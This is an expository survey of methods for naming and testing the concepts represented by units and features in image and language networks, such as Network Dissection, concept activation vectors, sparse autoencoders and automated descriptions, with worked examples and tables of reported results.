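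A single unit may respond to several different things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) recounts how Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activate one unit of an image network, using slightly different settings each time. The results looked like cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Naming methods differ in how they treat polysemantic units and in which names they can produce. Some start from a fixed list of concepts, while others find features first and name them afterward.

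### Matching units to annotated pictures

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) start from images in which people have already labelled the concepts. Their dataset, Broden, merges several older datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the images are labelled pixel by pixel, so a pixel on a black cat's leg can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

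The method applies to convolutional networks, in which each unit applies one small filter at every position in the image. The unit's activity is then a coarse picture that shows where it responds. The program runs the whole collection through the network and finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the coarse picture to the size of the image, keeps the region above that level, and compares this region with the region that people marked for each concept. The score is the intersection over union:

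IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

The program adds up the pixels over all the relevant images before dividing. Suppose a unit's region has 30 pixels, the region marked "dog" has 50, and they share 20. Then 30 + 50 − 20 = 60 pixels lie in at least one region, and the IoU is 20/60, or 0.33. The label's pixel-level precision is 20/30 (0.67) and its recall is 20/50 (0.4). The IoU is lower than both because its denominator includes both the 10 pixels in the unit's region that aren't marked "dog" and the 30 "dog" pixels outside it.

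The unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of 1,000 pixels each that share only 77 have a union of 1,923 and a score of 0.04. More than nine-tenths of the unit's active pixels can therefore lie outside the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that Bau and colleagues give no reason for this threshold, and that even their best examples score only about 0.3.

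Scores are low partly because of how the method works. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit whose region covers 0.5% can score at most 0.1, even if it never responds to anything else. Two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025 by chance, far below the threshold of 0.04, although picking the best of 1,197 concepts makes a higher chance score more likely. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many units pass but not how networks rank. A score just above the threshold may therefore be useful for comparing networks, but it is weak evidence for the label on a particular unit.

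A unit can also be better at detecting an object than at outlining it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an "airplane" unit with an IoU of only 0.09 in VGG-16, a network trained to classify scenes. Applying a cut-off to the unit's peak activity separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a different dataset, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplane pictures that pass the cut-off and the share of other pictures that don't.

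That figure doesn't imply high precision. Suppose 85.6% of aeroplane pictures pass the cut-off, 85.6% of other pictures fail it, and 2 in every 1,000 pictures show aeroplanes. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 1.7 aeroplane pictures and 144 others then pass, so the precision of "airplane" is only about 1%. A higher cut-off would improve the precision but miss more aeroplanes.

Network Dissection can only return names in its collection, Broden. *Shape or Texture* (2021) points out that Broden has no shape concepts, so a unit that responds to round outlines must receive the name of some round thing or no name. Even when Broden has a suitable word, a person might choose a different one. For one unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the program returned "crosswalk".

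The method also hides polysemantic units, because it reports only the highest-scoring label. Bau and colleagues show a unit that responds to both horses and dogs. Suppose such a unit is active on 80 pixels, 40 on horses and 40 on dogs, and each animal covers 100 pixels. "Horse" and "dog" each score 40/140, or 0.29. If the method reports "horse", the label looks well supported although half of the active pixels show dogs. "Horse or dog" would score 80/200, or 0.4, but it isn't one of the candidate labels.

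Single units are still worth examining because they can match human concepts much more often than random directions do. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activity of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation lost no information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the layers above the rotated one and reached an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without rotation, so the network could work about as well with either set of units.

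### Finding a direction for a chosen concept

In 2018, Kim and colleagues published a method for testing whether a layer represents a concept, such as stripes, by finding a direction in the layer's activity rather than a single unit. Researchers collect pictures with and without stripes, record the layer's activity for each, and fit a classifier that separates the two sets with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

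Suppose a layer has two units. Three striped pictures produce the activations (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6), and three plain ones produce (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). No cut-off on either unit separates striped pictures from plain ones, because the two groups' values alternate. But the first value minus the second is 1 for every striped picture and −1 for every plain one. The direction (1, −1) therefore represents stripes in these examples, although neither unit does alone.

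The person can then move the activity along this direction and see whether the network's prediction changes. Kim and colleagues used this method to find that one image classifier associated aprons with women.

A person can test any concept they can gather examples of, whether or not it has a one-word name. Polysemantic units are less of a problem, since the direction can combine them with other units that cancel the unwanted responses. But the examples can be ambiguous. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may stand for "orange". Adding pictures of pumpkins without basketballs would help distinguish the two. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also notes that the method cannot reveal a concept people don't already have, because nobody could supply the examples.

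### Mapping a whole layer's activity

A self-organising map can show how a concept is spread over a layer's activity without reducing the concept to one direction. In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, d'Aquin (2023) trains a separate 15-by-15 map on each layer's activity. He records how often each map unit is the best match for an input across the whole dataset, then does the same for only the inputs that belong to a known concept, such as French painters. If the concept's inputs are distributed over the map in the same proportions as the whole dataset, the layer does little to distinguish them.

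The relative entropy measures how much the two patterns differ:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the share of the concept's inputs that a map unit wins, q is the share of all inputs that the unit wins, and the sum runs over the map units. On a map with four units that each win a quarter of all inputs, a concept whose inputs are split 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 among the units has a relative entropy of about 0.45. If the concept's inputs are split evenly, the relative entropy is 0.

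d'Aquin applied this to a network that reads painters' biographies and predicts whether a major museum displays their work. "Painters from Florence" stood out in the last layer before the output, which may mean that the network used something related to Florence in its predictions. "Painters from Antwerp" stood out in the first layer. d'Aquin suggests that such biographies use distinctive vocabulary, which need not affect the prediction.

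The relative entropy also tends to be higher for small groups. Suppose all 225 map units win equally often. A group of 151 inputs, the number of French painters in the dataset, can reach at most 151 of those units, so its relative entropy is at least ln(225/151), or 0.40, even if the inputs have nothing in common. For a group of 20 inputs, the minimum is 2.4. Comparing one concept across layers is therefore safer than comparing concepts of very different sizes.

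This method can return only the labels that come with the dataset. It doesn't need each unit of the original network to represent a single concept, because each input to the map is a pattern over the whole layer. But a map unit can win for several concepts. If units in one corner of the map win for all the painters from Florence and all those from New York, both groups can have a high relative entropy even though the map doesn't separate them.

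### Finding classes and the connections between them

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, starts without a list of concepts. It takes a set of pictures of one category and divides each picture into regions with similar activity, beginning at the highest layer under study and using each lower layer to divide the regions further. It then runs each region through the network with the rest of the picture blanked out, and clusters the results from all the pictures for each layer. Each cluster is a candidate class for that layer.

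A variant of concept activation vectors then estimates how much each class in a lower layer contributes to each class in a higher one. In a network that recognises tow trucks, early classes for oriented patterns and brown colour contributed to a class for green and brown oriented patterns. In higher layers, classes for wheels and asphalt contributed to one for "wheel on the road". The last convolutional layer had one class for foreground objects, such as tow trucks, and another for backgrounds, such as roads and trees.

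The program returns groups of picture fragments, and a person has to name them. A polysemantic unit can take part in several classes because the program clusters patterns of activity instead of naming units. However, a wheel on a blank background is an unusual picture, so the network may respond to it differently than to a wheel on a truck. A person should therefore look at the whole pictures as well as the fragments before choosing a name.

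### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also finds features before anyone names them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity h as a combination of a few features from a large set:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any one input. Training reduces the reconstruction error while limiting how many features are active, often by penalizing the sum of their strengths.

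An autoencoder can separate the different things a polysemantic unit responds to. Suppose three units have the activity (1, 1, 0) for pictures of cats and (1, 0, 1) for pictures of cars, so the first unit responds to both. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each of these directions and represent a picture with a cat and a car, (2, 1, 1), as their sum. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have found such features interpretable and potentially less mixed than single neurons, and have trained autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude.

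The autoencoder returns directions and strengths, not words, so the person or program that describes the features chooses all the words. But the autoencoder's size affects which concepts there are to describe.

Suppose a layer represents three equally common kinds of bird: songbirds, waterbirds and birds of prey. Each bird activates a shared "bird" direction and a direction for its kind, both with strength 1, and all these directions are at right angles. If an autoencoder has only one feature for birds, it reconstructs them best when that feature is the average of the three patterns. This feature responds equally to every bird, and a person would label it "bird". It leaves a squared error of 2/3 per bird because it does not distinguish the kinds.

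With three features, the autoencoder can give each kind of bird its own feature and reconstruct every bird exactly, still using one active feature at a time. Researchers call this feature splitting. Adding a fourth feature for "bird" would not reduce the error, and each bird would need two features with strengths adding up to 2, instead of one with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty therefore favours leaving the general feature out. A person who inspected only the larger autoencoder might conclude that the layer doesn't represent birds in general, although the layer has a direction for "bird".

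An autoencoder can also learn a general feature that has exceptions. Suppose most birds have only the shared direction, while penguins also have a second direction. The autoencoder could describe a penguin with a "bird" feature and a "penguin" feature, each with a strength of 1. It could instead use a single feature that points midway between the two directions, with a strength of 1.41. Both versions reconstruct every bird exactly, but the penalty is lower with the single feature. The "bird" feature is then inactive on penguins. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature also covers what the general one would have represented.

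The feature's strongest examples would all be birds, so they would not reveal the gap. To find it, a person has to search the collection for birds that don't activate the feature.

An autoencoder with few features may leave out rare concepts because representing common ones reduces its average error much more. If leaving out a concept adds 1 to the squared error whenever it occurs, a concept that occurs in one input per thousand adds 0.001 to the average error, while one that occurs in one input per million adds 0.000001. A rare concept's absence from the autoencoder is therefore poor evidence that the original network doesn't represent it. Comparing autoencoders of several sizes can help, but no size is guaranteed to match the level of detail of human words.

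### Descriptions written by language models

A large autoencoder may have too many features for people to describe by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic way to describe neurons, the individual units of a language model. GPT-4 receives text excerpts with a neuron's activity on each word and writes a short description of the neuron. A language model then predicts the neuron's activity on text from this description alone, and the description's score measures how closely the predictions follow the real values.

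OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but reported in its announcement that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans. The average score in layer 10 was only 0.147, according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. If we read the score as a correlation, the descriptions accounted for about 2% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity. When Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easy to explain instead of using individual neurons, the average rose to 0.718. Treating each neuron as one feature may therefore be part of the difficulty. Scores also fell sharply when the model being explained was larger.

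A language model can return any phrase, so its vocabulary is much wider than Broden's. It can describe a polysemantic unit as "cats or the fronts of cars", but if the examples all show cats, it will probably write "cats". Asking for a description can also lead it to describe a pattern where there is none. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) therefore lets the describing model answer "Uninterpretable" and asks it to rate its confidence in any description it gives. But Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident neuron descriptions.

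### Image classifiers often become easier to name with depth

In image classifiers, units in higher layers are often easier to name, even though more processing separates them from the raw input. Zhou and colleagues asked people to describe the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and asked other people to check the descriptions. In the table, a unit is interpretable if its description passed this check. The last column gives the share of these units for which raters also accepted Network Dissection's label.

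| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 | 151 | 71% |

Materials make up the remaining interpretable units. The share of units that people could name rose unevenly across the layers and was highest in the fifth, where the automatic labels also worked best.

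Bau and colleagues' 2020 study counts the concepts matched by units in two layers of VGG-16, counting each concept once, however many units match it. A computer vision model, instead of people, marks the concepts. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28, 25, 9 and 8, so most of the increase came from objects.

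Counting distinct concepts puts lower layers at a disadvantage. Broden has 584 object classes but only 11 colours, so the 36 colour units in AlexNet's first layer could add at most 11 to the count, however clear each one was. The rise also may not continue to the top of the network. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) notes that units in the layer after AlexNet's convolutional layers often combine several concepts.

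Training helps explain why upper layers match object names. People chose the classes that these networks learned to predict, so training favoured features that help tell human categories apart. Bau and colleagues' 2017 study compared versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks. The version trained on labelled scenes had units matching the largest number of distinct concepts. Self-supervised versions, which learned from tasks such as solving picture puzzles or predicting colours, developed many texture units but relatively few object units. The network that learned to colour grey pictures had almost no colour units, presumably because its inputs contained no colour.

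Labels can encourage a network to learn a concept that they don't name. The network with the "airplane" unit was trained on a scene dataset that has no aeroplane label but does have "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and detecting aeroplanes helps the network recognise these places.

Units can also match human concepts in a network trained without human labels, as Bau and colleagues found in one that learned to generate pictures of kitchens. In its fifth layer, 19 units matched objects, 41 matched parts, one matched a material and six matched colours. This layer, about a third of the way through the network, matched the most object and part classes. A generator's later layers have to produce pixels, whereas a classifier's have to produce a category, so the kind of output may matter as much as depth to what a layer's units match.

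All these networks are convolutional, so the results don't settle what happens in vision transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image at every layer.

### Language models show a less regular pattern

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A feature near the model's output may be active in many sentences that share no topic but could all continue with "table". The feature clearly makes "table" more likely, so it may be easier to describe by this effect than by the text that activates it.

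*SAE Interprets MoE* gives its describing model both the texts that activate a feature and the words that the feature makes more likely. The instructions also tell the model to expect specific words and local patterns in early layers, abstract features in middle layers, and effects on the next token in late layers. This may improve the descriptions, but they can't then serve as independent evidence that features change across layers in this way.

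Studies that directly measure the effect of depth disagree about which layers are easiest to describe. *CE-Bench* (2025) tested autoencoders at six depths of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and gave the highest interpretability scores to layers 10 and 15, in the middle of the model.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested five depths of the larger Gemma-2-9B, using autoencoders with about 16,000 features. All scores were highest at 30% of the model's depth and dipped at 50%. In the later layers, scores for describing what activated a feature recovered to above 80%, while scores for describing its effect on the output kept falling and were lowest at 90% depth. This suggests that late features are not always easier to describe by their effects.

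In *From Input to Output* (2026), by contrast, the deepest layer tested, layer 24, had the best overall results. The first descriptions of its features scored 0.468 for their effect on the output, compared with 0.230 at layer 0. An automated agent then tested and revised the descriptions, which raised both scores to nearly 0.7 even though the features had not changed. At least in this experiment, a low first score partly reflected how thoroughly the program had searched for a good description.

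These results don't give a single ranking of layers, because the studies used different models and scores. *From Input to Output* does find that the subject of the descriptions changes with depth. Features at layer 0 often concern punctuation, capital letters or pieces of words, those at layer 6 often concern associations between words, and many at layer 18 concern meaning. A person can name a comma feature and a legal-dispute feature equally well, but needs different evidence for each.

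### Words that the model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens translates a layer's activity into words from the language model's own vocabulary, so it needs no separate model to write descriptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) measures how a small change in one layer's activity affects what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. If a change raises the score for "orange" by 0.8 in one context and 0.2 in another, its average effect across the two is 0.5. Averaging favours words that the activity makes more likely across many contexts over effects specific to one sentence.

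For a new input, the lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and a person reads the highest-ranked words. Each label is a single token, so the lens can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. But it doesn't need a separate unit for each concept. If an activity pattern combines several concepts, several words can rank near the top.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, although the model wrote nothing about fruit. In the last few layers, the lens showed the next piece of the sentence instead. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at later and later layers. It then switched to the text being copied, as before.

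Across many inputs, the lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Meaningful words appeared between about 38% and 92% of the way through, and the layers after that mainly showed the next token. By this method, features become easier to name with depth, but in the last layers the names mainly describe the upcoming output instead of the concepts the model is processing.

Sparse autoencoders find describable features, such as punctuation, in early layers. The noise there may therefore come from a failure of the lens, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. To check whether the boundary was only an effect of the lens, they replaced the input for a country name with a mixture of two countries. In the early layers, the activity changed gradually with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled close to the activity for one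 country or the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so something in the model itself seems to change at about that depth.

The part of the activity that the lens can put into words never accounts for more than 10% of the variation, even in the middle layers, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice by changing the activity. When they changed only the part that the lens captures, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed only the rest.

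The model can also use a class without making its name available. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model predicted one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when Gurnee and colleagues asked which part of speech would come next. Someone who relied on the lens alone could therefore overlook a distinction the model was using.

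## Testing whether a label is right

A name for a unit is a guess about the unit's class, whichever method produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check of this guess be able to refute it. Asking people whether the pictures that suggested the label "dog" show dogs is hardly a check, because they will almost certainly say yes. The paper also borrows Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model does), and a label can have either without the other.

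In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 images, 400 show dogs. A unit in an image classifier is active on 100 of the images, and 90 of those show dogs. The label "dog" therefore has a precision of 90/100, or 0.90, and a recall of 90/400, or 0.225. It describes most of the images that activate the unit but doesn't define that set, because the unit is inactive on 310 of the dog images.

### New examples across the whole range of activity

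The test that takes the least work uses images that played no part in choosing the label. The tester sorts the images that activate the unit by how strongly they activate it, then looks at some from every level. Suppose the invented unit's 100 active images form four bands of 25, with 25, 25, 23 and 17 dogs from the strongest band to the weakest. Precision is then 1 in the top band and 0.68 in the bottom one. A tester who looked only at the top band would miss the ten images without dogs.

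The silent images also matter, but a random sample of them is easy to misread. The 9,900 silent images include 310 dogs, over three times as many as activate the unit, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about three, which looks like a minor flaw. Sampling images that match the label is more efficient. If the tester picks 40 of the 400 dogs at random, only about nine will activate the unit, which makes the low recall obvious.

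Many published checks are weaker than this. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) has a language model judge each label on 10 of the feature's strongest examples and 15 random ones. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes a label from at most five top examples and checks it on other active examples and random inactive ones. If someone tested "dog" on the invented unit's 10 strongest images and 15 random ones, the label would have a 61% chance of getting every random image right, which would give it a perfect score.

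### How well people can predict a unit's activity

Experiments measure how much people learn about a unit from its strongest examples. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared photographs with feature visualisations, which are images that a program makes by starting from noise and changing the pixels to raise a unit's activity. Participants saw reference images for one feature map of Inception V1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. They then chose which of two new photographs activated that feature map strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

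| Reference images | Participants | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 23 | 73% | 64% |

Synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants. One possible objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs.

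The task was deliberately easy, because the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activity. For the invented unit, a person would choose a spaniel over a lorry whether they had "dog", "animal" or "something furry" in mind, so a correct answer does little to show which label is right. Borowski and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how helpful the images are, and they were often surprised that participants had answered correctly.

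Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger models are easier to interpret. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, and 76,000 of those responses passed all their quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

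Layer depth also made little difference in most of these models, though people did better on later layers in the two models trained on 400 million images. This is consistent with the finding that units in later layers are often easier to name, because a person can match stripes with stripes in an earlier layer as easily as dogs with dogs in a later one.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the models by using test photographs that produced less extreme activity, starting at the 99th percentile, while keeping the reference images the same. Accuracy fell sharply even at this first step, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not necessarily easy to predict at less extreme levels. The strongest examples therefore give people a limited idea of how a unit behaves over the rest of its range.

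Later work has qualified the comparison between models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that an automated version of the task agreed with the human results, but that the differences between models came mainly from a small group of units that were very hard to interpret. Other research found that testing single neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* therefore tests features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. The 2023 result is good evidence about single units in models of up to 89 million parameters, but weaker evidence about features in much larger models.

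### When a synthetic image misleads

A feature visualisation may look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the unit normally responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an unaltered network, Inception V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, such as "cat". A good visualisation of the cat unit should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. Visualisations scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

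Any method that shows only a unit's extremes can also produce identical visualisations for units that behave very differently. Suppose two units both reach their highest activity, 1, on image A and their lowest, 0, on image B, but on nearly all other images one stays close to 0 and the other close to 1. Nobody could tell them apart from their visualisations. Guessing an activity of 0.5 for every image would never be wrong by more than 0.5, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

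Visualisations can still be useful without a guarantee, since people in the earlier experiments predicted extreme photographs from synthetic images well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to suggest labels but not to confirm them, and looking at dataset examples as well. However, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that even the dataset images that most activate a feature explain it well only when the feature responds to a particular place in the image.

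### Near misses

Random images rarely fall close to a label's boundary, so a tester has to find or make images that do. For "dog", these include dogs that differ from the ones that suggested the label, such as a hairless dog or a dog seen from behind, and things that resemble those dogs, such as a wolf, a toy dog or a cat in the same pose. If the label is right, the unit should respond to the dogs and not to the others.

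Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. All had scored at least 0.8 on the original measure, which put them among the best. For each description, GPT-3.5 suggested 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether they activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fit the description.

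The average precision was 0.50 and the average recall 0.64 (the paper uses the two names the other way round). So on average, half the text that activated a neuron did not fit its description, and the neuron did not activate on about a third of the text that fit. One neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real descriptions did contain some information. But descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher did not do better on this test. The correlation was −0.1, though it might have been higher if the sample had included low-scoring descriptions.

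*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates new images from the suggested concept and checks whether the neuron responds to them. This helps when a collection has few suitable near misses. But in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) warn that tests relying only on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow. If the invented unit responds to every generated picture of a spaniel facing the camera, the label "spaniel facing the camera" passes, even though the unit may also respond to other kinds of pictures that were not tested.

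### Rival labels

The tester can look for a better label than "dog" by comparing the 90 dogs that activate the unit with the 310 that don't. They may differ in breed, pose, size in the picture or background. Suppose most of the 90 face the camera and most of the 310 do not. The ten active images without dogs also help, since eight show wolves or foxes facing the camera. The tester then writes down several candidate labels and scores each on the whole collection.

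| Label | Images it fits | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2,000 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Dog | 400 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Spaniel facing the camera | 30 | 29 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Dog facing the camera | 110 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dog, wolf or fox facing the camera | 120 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. "Animal" has the best precision and "spaniel facing the camera" has the best recall, but both are poor labels. The last of the five labels is the best. It is narrower than "dog" in pose but broader in species.

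The tester chose this label because it fit these 10,000 images, so its score may be partly luck, especially if the tester tried many candidates. The label needs to be tested on new images. The unit might instead respond to something nobody has tested yet, such as two dark eyes above a dark nose, whatever the species. Pictures of a bear's face, a teddy bear and a dog with its eyes closed would help decide between the two labels.

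The choice of score can decide which label scores highest. Accuracy is the share of images on which the label and the unit agree. The label "dog" is wrong about 310 dog images on which the unit is silent and ten images without dogs on which it is active, so its accuracy is 96.8%. A label that fits no image has a higher accuracy, 99%, because it is wrong only about the 100 images on which the unit is active.

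Oikarinen and colleagues looked for scores with this kind of fault. They started with a correct label for a unit and damaged it in two ways. One check removed half the inputs the label applied to, making it too narrow. The other added random inputs until the label applied to twice as many, making it too broad. A sound score should fall in both checks. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in simulations and in real vision and language models.

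Only five of the 18 scores passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision alone failed to detect labels that were too broad, and recall alone often failed to detect labels that were too narrow. This is a serious problem for the common practice of showing people a unit's strongest examples and asking whether the label fits, because that measures only precision.

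The choice of inputs can also make a sound score unreliable. Correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of real units when the inputs were a fair sample, but for only 60.3% when half the inputs were the unit's strongest examples and the other half were random. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this explains why GPT-4's descriptions could score well at first and badly on the near-miss test.

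Passing both checks doesn't prove that a score is good, so a further test applied the scores to units whose meaning was already known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. It uses the strength of each response, whereas F1 depends on where someone sets the threshold between active and silent.

### Training again from another random start

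A label may fit a feature that would not have appeared if training had started from different random numbers. Researchers can check this by retraining either the whole network or only the sparse autoencoder that extracts features from it. If they retrain only the autoencoder and the features change, the change comes from the autoencoder, because the network stayed the same.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, retrained only the autoencoder. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for reconstructing the layer's activity. For each type of direction, an algorithm paired every feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other, making the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if both types of direction gave the same pairing and had a cosine similarity of at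 least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46°).

Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, although the feature matched with it in the other autoencoder was unrelated. So a description can be right about a feature that another run would not produce. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a layer's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

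Overlap depends on the autoencoders' design and training. Features overlapped more between older autoencoders, which penalise the total strength of their features, than between those that allow a fixed number k of features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap, while more features reduced it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that k has a large effect. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with a k of 64, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

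*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. In their experiments, stable features contributed most to reconstructing the layer's activity and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and often responded to rare surface forms in the text, but groups of them could still reflect something that reappeared in every run.

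For example, in two dimensions, one run might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might learn (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5), the same pair rotated by 60°. The best pairing has a cosine similarity of 0.5 for both features, so neither counts as shared, even though both pairs span the same plane. A person could safely say that the layer uses this plane, but the labels for the individual directions would depend on the run.

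Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which features are likely to be unstable without it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* does this using six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, its method identifies the stable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each feature is active.

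For the dog unit, the tester would retrain the classifier and look for a unit that is active on mostly the same images. If the closest match is active on 95 images, 80 of which also activate the original unit, the overlap is 80 of the 115 images that activate either unit, or 0.70. If the tester found no match, the label could still be right for the original network, but there would be reason not to expect a unit for the same class in other networks.

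### An untrained network as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a test that gives it the same scores as a trained network cannot show that a label describes something learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which of the words marked in a text actually activated the feature.

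In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores. Scores were much lower for another control, in which each word received a new random code every time it occurred. This suggests that random models did so well because each word always had the same code. A random network then passes on some information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. A description such as "the word 'because'" may therefore be entirely accurate but describe the text rather than anything the model has learned.

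Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in what the features responded to. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in random models it stayed low.

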